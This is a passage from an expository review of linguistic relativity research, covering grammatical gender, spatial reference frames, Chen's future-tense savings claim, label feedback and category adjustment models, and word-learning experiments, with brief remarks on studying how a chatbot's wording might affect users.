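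Elpers, Jensen and Holmes repeated these experiments in 2022 as a registered replication, fixing their methods and analysis beforehand. Mahajan and Durgin (2025) summarise the results in *A conceptual replication of an implicit test of grammatical gender effects*. The similarity ratings, from large samples of German and Spanish speakers, showed no sign of an effect of grammatical gender. The Gumbuzi result did replicate, but some participants said what they thought the experimenters wanted, and Elpers and colleagues concluded that such guesses probably explained the result.

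Comparing a toaster with a king might be too blunt a test, so Mahajan and Durgin tried an older, more indirect one. Konishi reported in 1993 that German and Spanish speakers rate things as more "potent", roughly bigger and stronger, when the noun is masculine. People tend to associate potency with men, but researchers can measure it without mentioning gender. To avoid favouring convenient examples, Mahajan and Durgin used software to pick, from the 4,000 most frequent English nouns, those whose translations had opposite genders in German and Spanish. After light trimming, 82 nouns remained.

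In the first experiment, 95 German and 99 Spanish speakers rated the nouns in English. They rated masculine nouns slightly less potent than feminine ones, the opposite of Konishi's result, and a Bayesian test gave odds of 24.5 to 1 against Konishi's hypothesis. In the second, 149 German and 164 Spanish speakers rated nouns in their own languages, as in Konishi's study. The odds were 8 to 1 in favour of grammatical gender having no effect. The Spanish result is less clear because the ratings did not group into a potency scale as expected, but averaging the intended scales instead gave almost the same odds (7.3 to 1).

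The results for animals are different. In *Feminine fox, not so feminine box*, Brand, Preininger and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 4,621 participants, comparing speakers of Czech, which has grammatical gender, with speakers of English. In the first, people rated 800 words from very masculine (−3) to very feminine (+3). The table shows how much more feminine they rated words that are feminine in Czech than words that are masculine.

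| Words for | Czech speakers, Czech words | Czech speakers, English words | English speakers, English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.88 | 3.71 | 3.87 |
| Animals | 1.44 | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| Inanimate things | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The right-hand column is the most useful because the people in that group knew no Czech. Czech grammar cannot have influenced them, yet their ratings leaned the same way, so Czech gender is evidently not quite arbitrary. Dogs and moustaches, for example, seem masculine to people in both countries, and both words are masculine in Czech. Without the English group, the Czech speakers' entire gap would have looked like an effect of grammar. Subtracting the English figures from those of Czech speakers who rated the same English words leaves about 0.8 points for animals and 0.2 for inanimate things, though the difference for inanimate things was not statistically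 reliable.

In the third experiment, 366 Czech and 240 English speakers saw a grey picture for 1.5 seconds and then quickly chose which of two faces went with it. When the choice was between a woman's and a man's face, the odds that a Czech speaker would choose the woman's were about three times as high for animals with feminine Czech names as for animals with masculine ones. For English speakers, the odds were less than twice as high. Pictures of objects produced no reliable effect in either group. Both groups saw an axe as masculine, for example, although the Czech word for it, *sekera*, is feminine. Only about 5% of participants guessed that the experiment was about grammatical gender, so deliberate use of grammar probably doesn't explain the result for animals.

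Brand and colleagues suggest that grammar gives people a cue where they lack better information. Few people can tell a frog's sex, but Czech speakers grow up calling frogs by a feminine noun. People usually have plenty of other evidence about a person's sex, and a box has no sex to guess. This may also explain part of the original 2003 result, since six of the 14 pictures Phillips and Boroditsky used were of animals, but they did not report results for animals separately.

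Some researchers still find that grammatical gender affects people's associations with objects, but the results differ by language and by which adjectives are counted. Flint and Ivanova had 432 people choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female adjective for each of 36 nouns. Grammatical gender affected Spanish speakers' choices but did not reliably affect those of German speakers. *The Influence of Grammatical Gender on Object Conceptualization Is Weak and Language-Dependent* reports a small effect in German and none in French. *The influence of grammatical gender on cognition*, which compares German with Farsi, a language without gender, found the effect mainly in the first adjectives that German speakers produced. In a 2017 experiment, a team that included Boroditsky found it only after excluding the first adjectives. Several of these tests also presented the gendered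 noun in the participants' own language, so they can't show that anyone thinks of keys as feminine when not using the word.

### North, south, left and right

English speakers usually describe small arrangements from their own point of view, as in "the cup is to the left of the plate". Linguists call this a relative frame of reference. A geocentric frame is based on directions fixed by the surroundings, as in "the cup is north of the plate". An intrinsic frame is based on the parts of the objects, as in "at the front of the truck". According to Bohnemeyer and Levinson, speakers of English, Dutch and Japanese describe things within reach with relative and sometimes intrinsic frames, but not geocentric ones. Speakers of Tseltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, use intrinsic and geocentric frames, but not relative ones.

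In *Linguistic and Non Linguistic Coding of Spatial Arrays*, Brown and Levinson (1993) tested whether this difference extends to memory by comparing Tseltal speakers from Tenejapa with Dutch speakers, using toy animals, mazes and chips. Suppose you face east and see a toy cow on a table heading to your left, which is north. You then turn round to face west, and the experimenter asks you to recreate the arrangement on a second table. You will point the cow south if you remembered it as heading left, or to your right if you remembered it as heading north. In tests of this kind, Dutch and English speakers mostly preserve left and right, while Tseltal speakers mostly preserve north and south.

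The groups behave differently even though nobody has to speak during the task, and the difference is much bigger than an eighth of a second in telling two blues apart. But the groups also differ in schooling, in how much time they spend indoors and in how well they know the land around them. In *Turning the tables*, Li and Gleitman (2002) held language constant by testing only monolingual English speakers. When they changed the available landmarks, the same population would solve rotation problems using either reference system. They also pointed to experiments in which rats in mazes and nine-month-old infants chose between reference systems according to their surroundings, which certainly wasn't because of vocabulary. On this view, living in a small rural community with a prominent landscape could lead people both to describe locations by compass direction and to remember them that way.

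In *Returning the tables*, Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002) replied that Li and Gleitman had overlooked the difference between geocentric and intrinsic frames and so misread their own results. If there is a toy pond at the north end of both tables, someone who remembers that the duck was heading for the pond will point it north on the second table without thinking about north. English speakers also talk this way, so such an answer would fit their language. If the experimenter moved the second pond to the south end, a person thinking about the pond would turn the duck round, but a person thinking about north would not. This is a good objection to treating every north-preserving answer as geocentric thinking, but it doesn't show that language made the Tseltal speakers respond as they did.

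One problem with the original task is that it has two correct answers. "Make it the same" can mean the same relative to your body or the same relative to your surroundings, and people may choose whichever reading is normal in their community. Haun et al. (2011) tested whether the results reflect a preference for one frame of reference or an ability to use it. Dutch and Namibian schoolchildren, whose languages favour different frames, did worse when told to use the unfamiliar one. Li et al. (2011) gave Tseltal-speaking adults problems with only one correct answer. The adults easily solved problems that required a body-based perspective, and generally did better on them than on problems that required fixed directions.

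The two results come from different communities and age groups, so both may be right. The Tseltal result is evidence against the idea that people who don't talk about left and right can't readily think in those terms. Li and Gleitman's approach explains both this result and the flexibility of English speakers well. It explains less well why the Namibian children kept struggling after the instructions had removed the ambiguity. Levinson's group can explain that through years of practice in one way of speaking, and can also explain why language and memory match in so many communities. However, a lifetime of navigating open country would give the same practice, and none of these experiments separates the effects of navigation from those of language.

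Other evidence supports a role for language in spatial reasoning, but not for any particular language. Gentner and three co-authors (2013) studied deaf children who had no conventional language and whose own gestures did not express spatial relations. These children did poorly on a nonverbal spatial task. Learning some spatial language may well help children reason about space, but the study compared children with and without such language, so it gives no reason to expect people who say "north" to think differently from people who say "left".

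Popular accounts often cite Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language whose speakers use compass directions to describe where things are, such as an ant on your "south leg." Pepinsky, in *Language, Thought, and Reality*, mentions evidence that its speakers keep track of their position better than speakers of related languages who live in similar ways. This comparison is better than one between Mexican villagers and Dutch city dwellers. However, some linguists dispute the claim that Guugu Yimithirr has no words for left and right.

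### Future tense and saving

The economist Keith Chen argued that grammar can affect how much people save. English speakers generally have to mark the future ("it will rain tomorrow"), while German speakers can say the equivalent of "it rains tomorrow". Chen reasoned that marking the future makes it feel more distant, and that people save less for a future that feels distant. In a 2013 paper in the *American Economic Review*, he reported that speakers of languages that don't require future marking save more, retire with more wealth and smoke less, after controlling for many economic and demographic differences.

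One could easily argue the opposite, that needing a special verb form to talk about tomorrow might make people think about it more often and save more. Since the theory could have explained either result, finding one of them gives it limited support, and the claim depends almost entirely on the correlation.

An invented example shows why such a correlation can mislead. Long ago, two peoples settled ten islands, five each. The first people had a future tense and spent their surplus on feasts. The second had no future tense and stored their grain. Over the centuries, each island's speech became a separate language, but the islanders kept their ancestors' tenses and customs. An economist who compares the ten languages today finds that speakers of the five without a future tense all save much more than speakers of the other five.

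If the ten languages were independent, this match would be impressive. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten islands save little, and only one matches the five with a future tense, so chance would produce the pattern one time in 252. But the islanders inherited both traits from two founding peoples, so the economist has only two independent cases. One founding people had the tense and one held the feasts, and the chance that the same people did both is one half. Surveying ten thousand islanders would measure their savings more precisely, but it would not add a third case.

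Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian statistician Francis Galton. Real languages are related in more complicated ways, and neighbours borrow both words and customs, so researchers have to estimate how much independent evidence they have. Roberts, Winters and Chen made such an estimate in 2015 to test Chen's earlier finding. The correlation generally became weaker once they allowed for shared descent and geography. It held in several tests but not in the strictest ones, which used data on individuals. They recommended experiments and case studies over more large surveys of this kind.

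In a 2022 article in *Language*, Pepinsky repeated Chen's analysis and found that the result does not hold once the statistics properly account for uncertainty. He also showed how easily the usual method finds implausible effects of grammar. Researchers who test many grammatical features against many survey answers, and treat every respondent as separate evidence, will find plenty of significant results, because people who share a language also share a history. Pepinsky openly wants such theories to fail, since colonial governments used similar ideas to call some peoples primitive, but his statistical argument doesn't depend on that.

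### Separating a language from the people who speak it

Some researchers have run experiments that randomly assign bilinguals to do a task in one of their two languages, so that culture and upbringing are the same in both groups. Pepinsky discusses an example that used Russian and Estonian to test whether a future tense affects patience. But the two languages also differ in other ways. Russian has gendered pronouns and six cases, while Estonian has no gendered pronouns and fourteen cases. Any of these differences, or the memories and habits that people connect with each language, could have affected participants' choices. Pepinsky calls language a "bundled treatment" because switching languages to change one feature changes all the others too.

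A second difficulty with such experiments is that they provide little evidence about whether a native language has a lasting effect on how people plan their lives. If fluent bilinguals become more patient when they switch to Estonian, the cause is something about using Estonian at that moment. This would fit Slobin's idea of "thinking for speaking."

Gumbuzi avoids the bundle because participants learned only its two words for *the*. But a grammar learned that morning is very different from one used since infancy, and participants can easily guess the purpose of such a simple task. To get both realism and control, researchers would have to randomly assign children to grow up with languages that differ in only one feature, which would be unethical. For gender, Brand and colleagues found a practical compromise: they asked people who knew no Czech to rate the same items. Those ratings show roughly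 how much of the pattern would exist without the grammar.

Studies of chatbots can run into all of these problems. People who use a model every day differ from people who avoid it in age, work and education, so a difference in how they reason may have nothing to do with the model's language. Comparing a thousand users of one chatbot with a thousand users of another doesn't isolate the effect of wording, even if researchers assign them at random, because the models also differ in accuracy, response length and how often they disagree with users, much as Russian and Estonian differ in more than tense. For a claim about models in general, such a study also has a sample size of only two, however many users it includes.

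Researchers on AI do have one option that Whorf's successors lack, since they can keep the model the same and change only its wording.

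## By what routes can words affect perception and memory?

Researchers who change only a chatbot's wording need some idea of how the new wording could affect readers. Psychologists have proposed several routes by which words might affect perception and memory. They disagree about how deep the effects go, but most proposals imply that words have the most effect when people are unsure of what they saw, have to remember it, or have a reason to name it.

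### Before, during and after speaking

The least controversial route is what Slobin calls thinking for speaking: people attend to whatever their language makes easy to express. Turkish speakers have to indicate whether they witnessed a past event, so they must keep track of that when they prepare to describe one. In *Learning to think for speaking*, Slobin (1991) argued that children learning a first language also adopt its framework for organising experience.

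Papafragou and colleagues found that the effect depends closely on whether people intend to speak. They tracked the eyes of English and Greek speakers as they watched animations of movement. Greek verbs, unlike English ones, usually express the path of a movement rather than its manner. When people knew they would have to describe the animation, Greek speakers were much more likely than English speakers to look at the path. When people simply watched, the two groups looked at much the same things until the very end, when the English speakers turned to the path and the Greek speakers divided their attention between path and manner. The team suspected that people were putting the scenes into words to help remember them.

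Wolff and Holmes (2011) describe this experiment in their review *Linguistic relativity* and sort the possible routes by whether language affects thought before, during or after its use. They reject the idea that people think in words. Anyone who notices that "Kids make nutritious snacks" has two meanings must represent each meaning in some way other than the sentence itself. They also reject the idea that language determines thought, partly because English, Spanish and Chinese speakers who named a set of storage containers very differently still judged the containers' similarity in much the same way. The table shows the routes they consider plausible.

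| Route | What language does | Would verbal interference remove the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking for speaking | Preparing a description directs attention to what the language readily expresses | Yes, if the description is silent |
| Meddler | A silent name helps or hinders a decision that people could make without it | Yes |
| Augmenter | Words allow people to do something that is hard or impossible without them | Yes |
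| Spotlight | Long use of a language makes some features stand out, even when people aren't using words | Less likely |
| Inducer | Using language leaves people in a particular mode of thinking for a while | Less likely |

The evidence is strongest for the augmenter. Speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language, have no words for exact numbers. When an experimenter laid out a row of nuts and asked them to match it with batteries, they put down more batteries for longer rows but rarely the right number. English speakers have similar trouble with exact quantities when verbal interference stops them from counting. Words can also supply a rule. To work out which way the last gear in a long interlocking row will turn, people can imagine the motion of each gear, or they can notice that odd and even gears turn in opposite directions and count.

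The evidence for the spotlight effect is weaker. Wolff and Holmes relied partly on grammatical gender experiments that later failed to replicate, and on spatial experiments whose results have a disputed cause. Korean offers a better example. Its verbs distinguish whether things fit together tightly or loosely, such as a lid and a jar, and Korean-speaking adults remain more sensitive to this difference than English-speaking adults. The experiments comparing them measured where people looked, so they show a difference in attention, not in what people can understand.

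Wolff and Holmes cite their own work as evidence for the inducer route. When the pedestal under a pictured plant disappears, people tend to imagine the plant falling, and so overlook small downward changes in its position. This happened far more with line drawings than with realistic images, unless participants had first written a description, even of a different scene. Participants wrote these descriptions themselves, so even if the effect of writing is real, someone who asks a chatbot to write the description may not experience it.

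### Label feedback

Words may affect perception while people are still looking at something. *Linguistically Modulated Perception and Cognition* (Lupyan, 2012) proposes a label feedback account, in which seeing a familiar thing activates its name within a few hundred milliseconds. The name then feeds back into visual processing and strengthens the features typical of things with that name. If so, hearing the word should increase the effect, and verbal interference should reduce it.

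In one experiment, Lupyan and Spivey showed people displays of several 2s and 5s. The task was to attend only to the 5s and press a button when a dot appeared by one of the numerals. These instructions stayed the same for 45 minutes, so hearing "five" before a display gave people no new information. They still responded faster when they heard it, even if the display lasted only a tenth of a second, too short for an eye movement. The benefit disappeared if more than about 1.6 seconds passed between the word and the display. A lasting benefit would have carried over to the trials without the word, so the experiment could detect only a temporary one.

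To explain how a name could do this, Lupyan trained a small artificial neural network to name chairs and tables. The word "chair" applied to many different chairs, so the network connected it strongly with features that most of them share, such as a back, and only weakly with features such as being brown. When the name fed back into the network, its representations of chairs became more alike and easier to separate from those of tables, but they lost detail about individual chairs. People seem to lose detail in a similar way, as they were later worse at recognising pictures of typical chairs and tables that they had named with those words.

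The account also implies that words with the same definition can have different effects. All 18 people whom Lupyan asked could say that a triangle is a three-sided figure. Yet they recognised isosceles triangles faster than scalene ones after the cue "triangle", and equally fast after the cue "three sides". In a related experiment, people overestimated the angle of tilted triangles more when the instructions used the word "triangle" than when they used "three-sided figure", and the difference lasted about 150 trials. Lupyan's explanation is that the word "triangle" brings to mind a typical triangle with a level base, which makes the tilted one look more tilted by contrast.

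Words may be particularly good at affecting perception because they leave out detail. The word "dog" covers all dogs, whereas a bark comes from a particular one. According to *Linguistic labels cue biological motion perception and misperception*, spoken names help people more than equally informative sounds do. However, *Neurolinguistic Relativity* points out that this account explains little or nothing about grammar, which also interested Whorf.

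Some of the evidence has a simpler explanation. *Semantic influences on object detection* notes that experimenters often paired a word with the same picture many times. People who repeatedly hear "umbrella" before the same picture of an umbrella may learn to look for one curved edge, which would tell us little about how the word normally affects perception. Other evidence is harder to explain this way. When the second letter appears slightly after the first, people are slower to see that B and b differ than that B and p differ, presumably because B and b share a name. In work that was still unpublished in 2012, Lupyan's team eliminated this difference by disrupting Wernicke's area, a part of the brain involved in language, with magnetic pulses. Pulses to a control site had no effect.

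### Category adjustment

Suppose you saw a green shirt yesterday and want to pick out its exact shade today. You remember the shade only roughly, but you know it was green, so your best guess lies somewhere between the shade you remember and a typical green. According to the category adjustment account, people make this kind of compromise without noticing.

Janellen Huttenlocher and colleagues developed the account to explain memory in general, not differences between languages. Regier and Xu (2017), in *The Sapir-Whorf hypothesis and inference under uncertainty*, describe one of her team's early tests, in which students tried to recall when their university had shown particular films. The students placed the films too close to the middle of the academic quarter, with larger errors for films shown longer ago. Regier and Xu replace the academic quarter with a category from a language, such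 as "green".

The model treats both the memory and the category as ranges of possible values. Each has a centre and a variance, which measures how widely the values spread. A vague memory has a large variance, and so does a word that covers many shades. The best estimate of the original is a weighted average:

estimate = (category variance × memory + memory variance × category centre) / (category variance + memory variance)

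Each value is multiplied by the other one's variance, so the less certain source counts for less. Suppose we number shades along a scale. You remember a shade at 60, a typical green is at 50, and the category has a variance of 100. While the memory is fresh, its variance might be 4:

(100 × 60 + 4 × 50) / 104 = 59.6

If a delay raises the memory's variance to 100, the estimate moves halfway to the typical green:

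(100 × 60 + 100 × 50) / 200 = 55

The word and the colour are the same in both cases, but the word's pull grows from 0.4 to 5. The model therefore predicts larger effects after a delay, in poor light, or in other conditions that leave people unsure. When they can see clearly, the effect may be too small to measure.

The same arithmetic can make colours with different names easier to tell apart. Suppose a typical blue is at 80, with the same variance, and you see a blue at 70. If your memory is vague, you remember the blue as 75 and the green at 60 as 55, so two shades that were 10 apart are now 20 apart. Two greens at 50 and 60 end up only 5 apart. In the full model, both categories influence each colour, which weakens the pull near a boundary. The colour scale doesn't change, so speakers of different languages could have the same colour vision and still remember colours differently.

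An exact number word is the extreme case. "Fifty-four" covers a single quantity, so its variance is zero and the formula gives 54, however vague the person's impression of the pile. Regier and Xu suggest this may explain why people without such words can only approximate, though they say the idea needs more detailed testing.

### How well the formula fits

In *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, Cibelli and colleagues first tested the model on 20 English speakers. Participants matched 19 hues on a colour wheel, five times each, either while the hue was in view or one second after it disappeared. They later rated how good an example of green and of blue each hue was. The experimenters used these ratings to fix the centres and variances of the two categories, so the memory variance was the only parameter left to fit.

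As predicted, people's matches were further from the true hue after the delay. A model that used both colour categories, green and blue, fitted best in both conditions, but with the hue in view it did only slightly better than a model with no categories. After the delay, its mean squared error was 0.00042, against 0.00099 without categories. This means its typical error was about 2% of the length of the colour scale, rather than about 3%. However, people's matches switched between the pull of green and the pull of blue more sharply than the model predicted.

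At least 13 of the 20 participants said they had used colour words to remember the hues, so silent naming may account for much of the effect. They often used words such as "teal", "seafoam" and "periwinkle", which are more specific than the model's.

Results from English speakers alone can't show that different languages have different effects, so Cibelli and colleagues returned to the earlier memory experiments with speakers of Berinmo, Himba and English. They built a model from each language's colour names and checked whether it fitted that language's speakers better than a model built from another language's names. The table gives the mean squared errors, where a lower number means a better fit.

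| Memory results from | Own language's categories | Other language's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Berinmo speakers | 0.0017 | 0.0080 (English) |
| English speakers | 0.0006 | 0.0019 (Berinmo) |
| Himba speakers | 0.0022 | 0.0039 (English) |
| English speakers | 0.0008 | 0.0029 (Himba) |

Using the wrong language's categories made the error roughly two to five times as large. This is good evidence that the pattern of memory follows the pattern of naming. It is weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because the researchers rescaled the model's results to match the highest and lowest scores in the data. They also had only a few average scores to fit for each language.

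More surprisingly, the model predicts that when two colours share a name, people will recognise the one closer to the typical colour more accurately. Suppose the typical green is still at 50, your memory is vague, and you have to choose between greens at 55 and 60. If you saw the 55, you remember it as 52.5 and can easily reject the 60. If you saw the 60, you remember it as 55, which matches the wrong option. Earlier experiments had found this asymmetry, and the model reproduced it in all three languages without further adjusting the memory variance. Pinker's objection that people simply remember a name as well as an image doesn't explain this result, since both colours have the same name.

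Not all the evidence fits. *Representational shifts made visible* reports that people's memories of labelled hues did not move towards the typical hue, and suggests that the labels may have made memory more accurate by drawing attention to hue. Regier and Xu also cite a 2015 article whose title calls Whorfian effects on colour memory "not reliable". They think that some replications may have failed because certainty was high. This might explain why Witzel and Gegenfurtner's trained participants showed no advantage at colour boundaries, but it could also be used to explain away any failure. To test it, researchers would need to measure uncertainty separately and check whether the effect rises and falls with it.

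### Deep or shallow?

Verbal interference often removes an effect of language, and researchers draw opposite conclusions from this. In a 2010 debate hosted by The Economist, the psychologist Lila Gleitman said that it counted against Whorf, because if the differences between speakers of different languages disappear as soon as they can't use words, their underlying thought and perception must be the same.

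Lupyan replied that this assumes a strict separation between verbal and non-verbal processing, which the brain may not have. If names become active almost whenever people look at familiar things, then people normally see under the influence of names, and verbal interference puts them in an unusual state. Names could then affect most of what people see, even if each effect is temporary.

Lalumera (2014), in *Whorfian Effects in Color Perception*, called lasting effects of language deep and momentary ones shallow, and concluded that the evidence on colour was not enough to tell which kind occurs. For example, the early brain signals in Greek speakers could have come from permanently altered colour processing or from colour names that became active very quickly. The failed retests since then make the question even harder to settle with colour.

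The best evidence for a deep effect is that the difference described earlier between English and Greek speakers' estimates of duration persisted under verbal interference. In the simulation in *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, names altered colour representations that the artificial networks had already formed, which shows how a lasting change could happen. But connections in these networks strengthen when neurons are active together, so some lasting change was almost inevitable.

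Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, think it is a mistake to choose between deep and shallow effects. Pinker had complained that speakers of different languages merely "tilt in different directions in a woolly task". That objection works only if people have fixed concepts that the task leaves unchanged. On the situated view, people assemble a concept each time they need it. For example, they think of a different kind of bird when choosing a pet than when planning a diet. If there is no permanent version of the concept, a temporary change to it is a real change. This is a considerable shift from the position that Athanasopoulos and other colleagues took in 2009.

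The situated view explains well why some effects appear or disappear depending on memory load and the task. But Athanasopoulos and colleagues treat both positive and negative results as informative about when language matters, and it is hard to see what result would count against their view. The special issue they introduce includes a null result on writing direction and an inconclusive one on names for smells. Gennari (2025), in *Situating language in higher-order cognition*, calls for theories that predict when people will draw on language.

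The situated view also does not establish how long an effect lasts. Even if every concept is temporary, researchers can test whether a chatbot's wording affects someone's judgement the next morning. People who had kept reading "triangle" might well stop overestimating angles once the instructions changed.

### When words should matter

The mechanisms overlap, but they predict effects under somewhat different conditions.

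| Mechanism | Effect likely | Effect unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking for speaking | People are describing something or preparing to | They have no reason to put it into words |
| Label feedback | The name is active and the thing is a typical example | Other words occupy inner speech, or the thing is an unusual example |
| Category adjustment | The thing is hard to make out, or people must recall it after a delay | They can see it clearly |
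| Words as a tool | The word supplies a quantity, rule or distinction that the task needs | People already have what they need |

A task can lead people to name things even if nobody mentions words. Gennari points out that people tend to answer in whatever way takes the least effort, and that open-ended questions leave them free to do so. Someone asked which of two plans feels riskier has no measurement to consult and may well rely on how each plan was described, whereas someone asked which plan costs more can look at the prices.

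Words have little effect through these routes unless they mark a real distinction. If two terms cover nearly the same cases and bring to mind nearly the same typical example, as "look at" and "delve into" do, the category adjustment formula gives almost the same estimate for both, no matter how poor the memory is.

Suppose two near-synonyms have typical examples at 50 and 52 on the scale used above. Swapping one word for the other changes the estimate by less than 0.1 when the memory is fresh and by 1 when it is vague, and the change can never exceed the 2 points between the words. Near-synonyms aren't always this close, as the triangles showed. A word with a more distant typical example could change the estimate more, as in the earlier case of a turquoise car that a caption calls "blue".

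## Can learning a new word or metaphor change how someone thinks?

Swapping a familiar word for a near-synonym changes little, but a chatbot can also teach people new words. Psychologists have tested something similar by teaching adults new words, or new uses of old ones, and then giving them a task that doesn't require words. In one experiment, about 20 minutes of practice with an unfamiliar metaphor changed how people estimated time. Evidence is mixed on whether naming a new category helps people learn it. Few of these experiments retested participants on a later day.

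### Names for aliens

In 2007 Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland asked American students to imagine exploring a planet with two kinds of alien, one to approach and one to avoid. One kind had a flatter base and a subtle ridge on its head, while the other had a rounder base and a smoother head. On each trial, the students saw one of 16 aliens, moved an explorer towards or away from it, and heard a bell if they were right or a buzzer if they were wrong. After the sound, some students also saw a name for that kind of alien, "leebish" or "grecious". They already knew from the bell or buzzer which kind it was, so the name added no information. Everyone did nine rounds of 16 trials, and the students who saw names learned faster.

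A second experiment, with 75 people, tested whether any extra cue would have helped. It compared written names, spoken names, no names and a movement. In the movement group, the alien moved up or down after each response to show which side of the planet it lived on. This cue was as informative as a name and kept the alien on the screen for longer, but only the names made people learn faster. The label feedback account is one possible explanation. If a name strengthens the typical features of leebish aliens, they should be easier to tell from grecious ones.

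The result has not held up consistently. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated the second experiment online with the same aliens and 76 adults aged 22 to 78. The groups given names learned no faster than the others, and over the whole task they averaged only about 1.5 percentage points more correct answers. People who heard the names did best, but people who read them did slightly worse than those who got no names. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, also report a failed online replication, apparently the same experiment.

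This failure isn't decisive. Each group had only 19 people, and Kaicher's analysis treats one person's nine rounds as if they came from nine different people. That makes the gaps between groups look more certain than they are, including the gap between hearing and reading the names. It also makes a difference in learning speed harder to detect, because the analysis counts ordinary differences between people as noise.

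Experiments in Germany have been more favourable. Werner's *The facilitating effect of redundant linguistic labels on concept formation* describes two experiments in which people moved a diver towards or away from two types of fish. Those who saw the names "Libach" and "Wonter" learned faster and still sorted the fish better a day later. In Werner, Braun and colleagues' *The special role of verbal labels in concept formation*, names again helped during training, and by the end they helped more than movements did. But once the names and feedback stopped, people who had seen names were only slightly ahead, and the difference was not reliable. Both are short conference abstracts without sample sizes, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them.

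Names may not always help people learn categories. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* presents a computational model in which a name leads people to expect a certain kind of category, which speeds up learning if the category is of that kind and slows it down otherwise. This could explain why results differ between categories, but not why Kaicher's participants gained so little from names for the original aliens.

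### Words people already know

Another way to study the effect of names is to compare things that are easy to name with things that are hard to name. Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Finding categories through words*, had people sort circles made of three coloured segments into two groups. The colour of one segment always determined the correct group. Some participants saw colours such as red and brown, where at least 80% of people in a large online survey had agreed on each colour's name. Other participants saw colours for which no more than 10% had used the same name, such as a yellowish green that some people call mustard.

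In the first experiment, 50 people did 24 trials each and averaged 84% correct with the easily named colours and 68% with the hard-to-name ones. The key colours in the easy set also differed more from each other, so Zettersten and Lupyan ran the experiment again with an easily named pair that was more alike than the hard pair. The advantage shrank but remained, at 83% against 75%.

Colours that are easy to name may also be more vivid or familiar, so the researchers also tested people with tangrams, figures made from simple pieces that can look like a duck or a camel. Rotating a figure makes the resemblance harder to see without changing its shape. Among 119 people, those who saw the figures the right way up got 72% correct and those who saw them rotated got 64%. The complexity of the shapes can't explain this difference, but the names may not be the cause either. A figure that looks like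 a duck also means more to people, and they might remember it better without thinking the word "duck".

Children show a smaller effect than adults. In *Nameability supports rule-based category learning in children and adults*, Zettersten, Bredemann and colleagues (2023) gave similar coloured circles to 90 adults and 97 children aged four to six. Easily named colours raised scores by about 1.1 standard deviations for adults and, in the final round of training, by about 0.6 for children. Children who knew more of the words for the hard-to-name colours also did better with those colours, though children with large vocabularies may learn more quickly in general.

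In Lupyan and Zettersten's *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, people tried to find the rule that separated two sets of six pictures. About 70% solved a problem in which one set showed three of something (edges, lines or figures) and the other showed four. Only about 21% solved one in which the shapes in one set were convex and those in the other were not, although this rule is geometrically simple. Every English speaker knows the word "three", but many don't know "convex".

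The obvious objection is that convexity may be hard to notice, which would also explain why people rarely name it. Lupyan and Zettersten accept that their results can't rule this out in individual cases. To settle the question, an experimenter could teach half the participants the word "convex" with a few example shapes, show the other half the same shapes without the word, and then give everyone the puzzle.

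### Number words

The strongest evidence that a word can be a tool for thinking still comes from speakers of Pirahã, a language without exact number words. Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that they made more errors as the number of objects grew. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2008 that Pirahã speakers could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made more mistakes when the experimenter hid the objects and they had to match the number from memory.

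The Pirahã speakers evidently understood what an exact match was, so they could grasp the idea without number words. But they had trouble remembering exact quantities. Someone who has counted nine nuts only has to remember the word "nine", while someone without the word has to remember the nuts themselves and can easily confuse nine with ten.

Nobody taught the Pirahã speakers number words in these experiments, and they differ from Americans in many other ways. Perhaps people who rarely need exact quantities get little practice at remembering them. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) cites a 2011 study that helps answer this objection. The study found that people without number words struggle with exact quantities even if they live in a society that uses numbers all the time.

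Lupyan et al. suggest that few people, if any, could invent number words on their own, although nearly everyone learns them easily once they exist. A vocabulary therefore gives people thousands of ideas that others have already worked out. But number words are useful because they belong to a system. To use "nine" as a memory aid, a person must know the number words in order and apply one to each object, a skill that takes children years to master. Learning such a system is a much bigger change than hearing a single new term once.

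### Long nights and big nights

Mandarin speakers can describe an earlier month as "up" and a later one as "down". In 2001 Lera Boroditsky reported that Mandarin speakers were more likely than English speakers to think of time as vertical, even when tested in English. She also reported that English speakers began to respond more like Mandarin speakers after practising vertical expressions for time. The study became a standard example of linguistic relativity, but in 2007 other researchers could not reproduce its results.

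*The long and small of it* (Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues, 2026), which Boroditsky co-authored, is a more recent study of how English speakers call a night long and Greek speakers call it big. The researchers first checked that people do talk this way. When asked to compare the durations of tones or dots, English speakers used words for length in 85% of their answers. Greek speakers used words for size or amount in half of theirs and words for length in only 11%.

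The researchers then gave 98 English and 47 Greek speakers the task with either growing lines or filling containers, so each person saw only one kind of display. The two groups differed in the expected way (p = 0.02 for the overall pattern). Data from 72 of these people had already appeared in a 2004 paper, so the evidence is not entirely new.

To test whether language could cause such a difference, Casasanto and colleagues randomly assigned 90 Stanford students to one of two kinds of training. One group completed 192 sentences with "longer" or "shorter", such as "A sneeze is ___ than a vacation". The other completed the same sentences with "more" or "less", which sounds odd in English but is closer to Greek. After about 20 minutes of training, everyone estimated durations in the container task.

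The table shows how many milliseconds longer people's estimates became when a line was 200 pixels longer or a container 200 pixels fuller. These figures follow from the slopes Casasanto and colleagues report for displays lasting two to four seconds.

| Group | Longer line | Fuller container |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers, no training | 312 | 108 |
| Greek speakers, no training | 120 | 232 |
| English speakers trained on "longer" and "shorter" | Not tested | 8 |
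| English speakers trained on "more" and "less" | Not tested | 236 |

After practising "more" and "less", English speakers were affected by fullness almost exactly as much as Greek speakers were. The difference between the two trained groups was statistically reliable (p = 0.01), and culture and upbringing can't explain it because the students were assigned at random. This is the best evidence in this area that learning a new way of talking can change how adults do a task that doesn't involve words.

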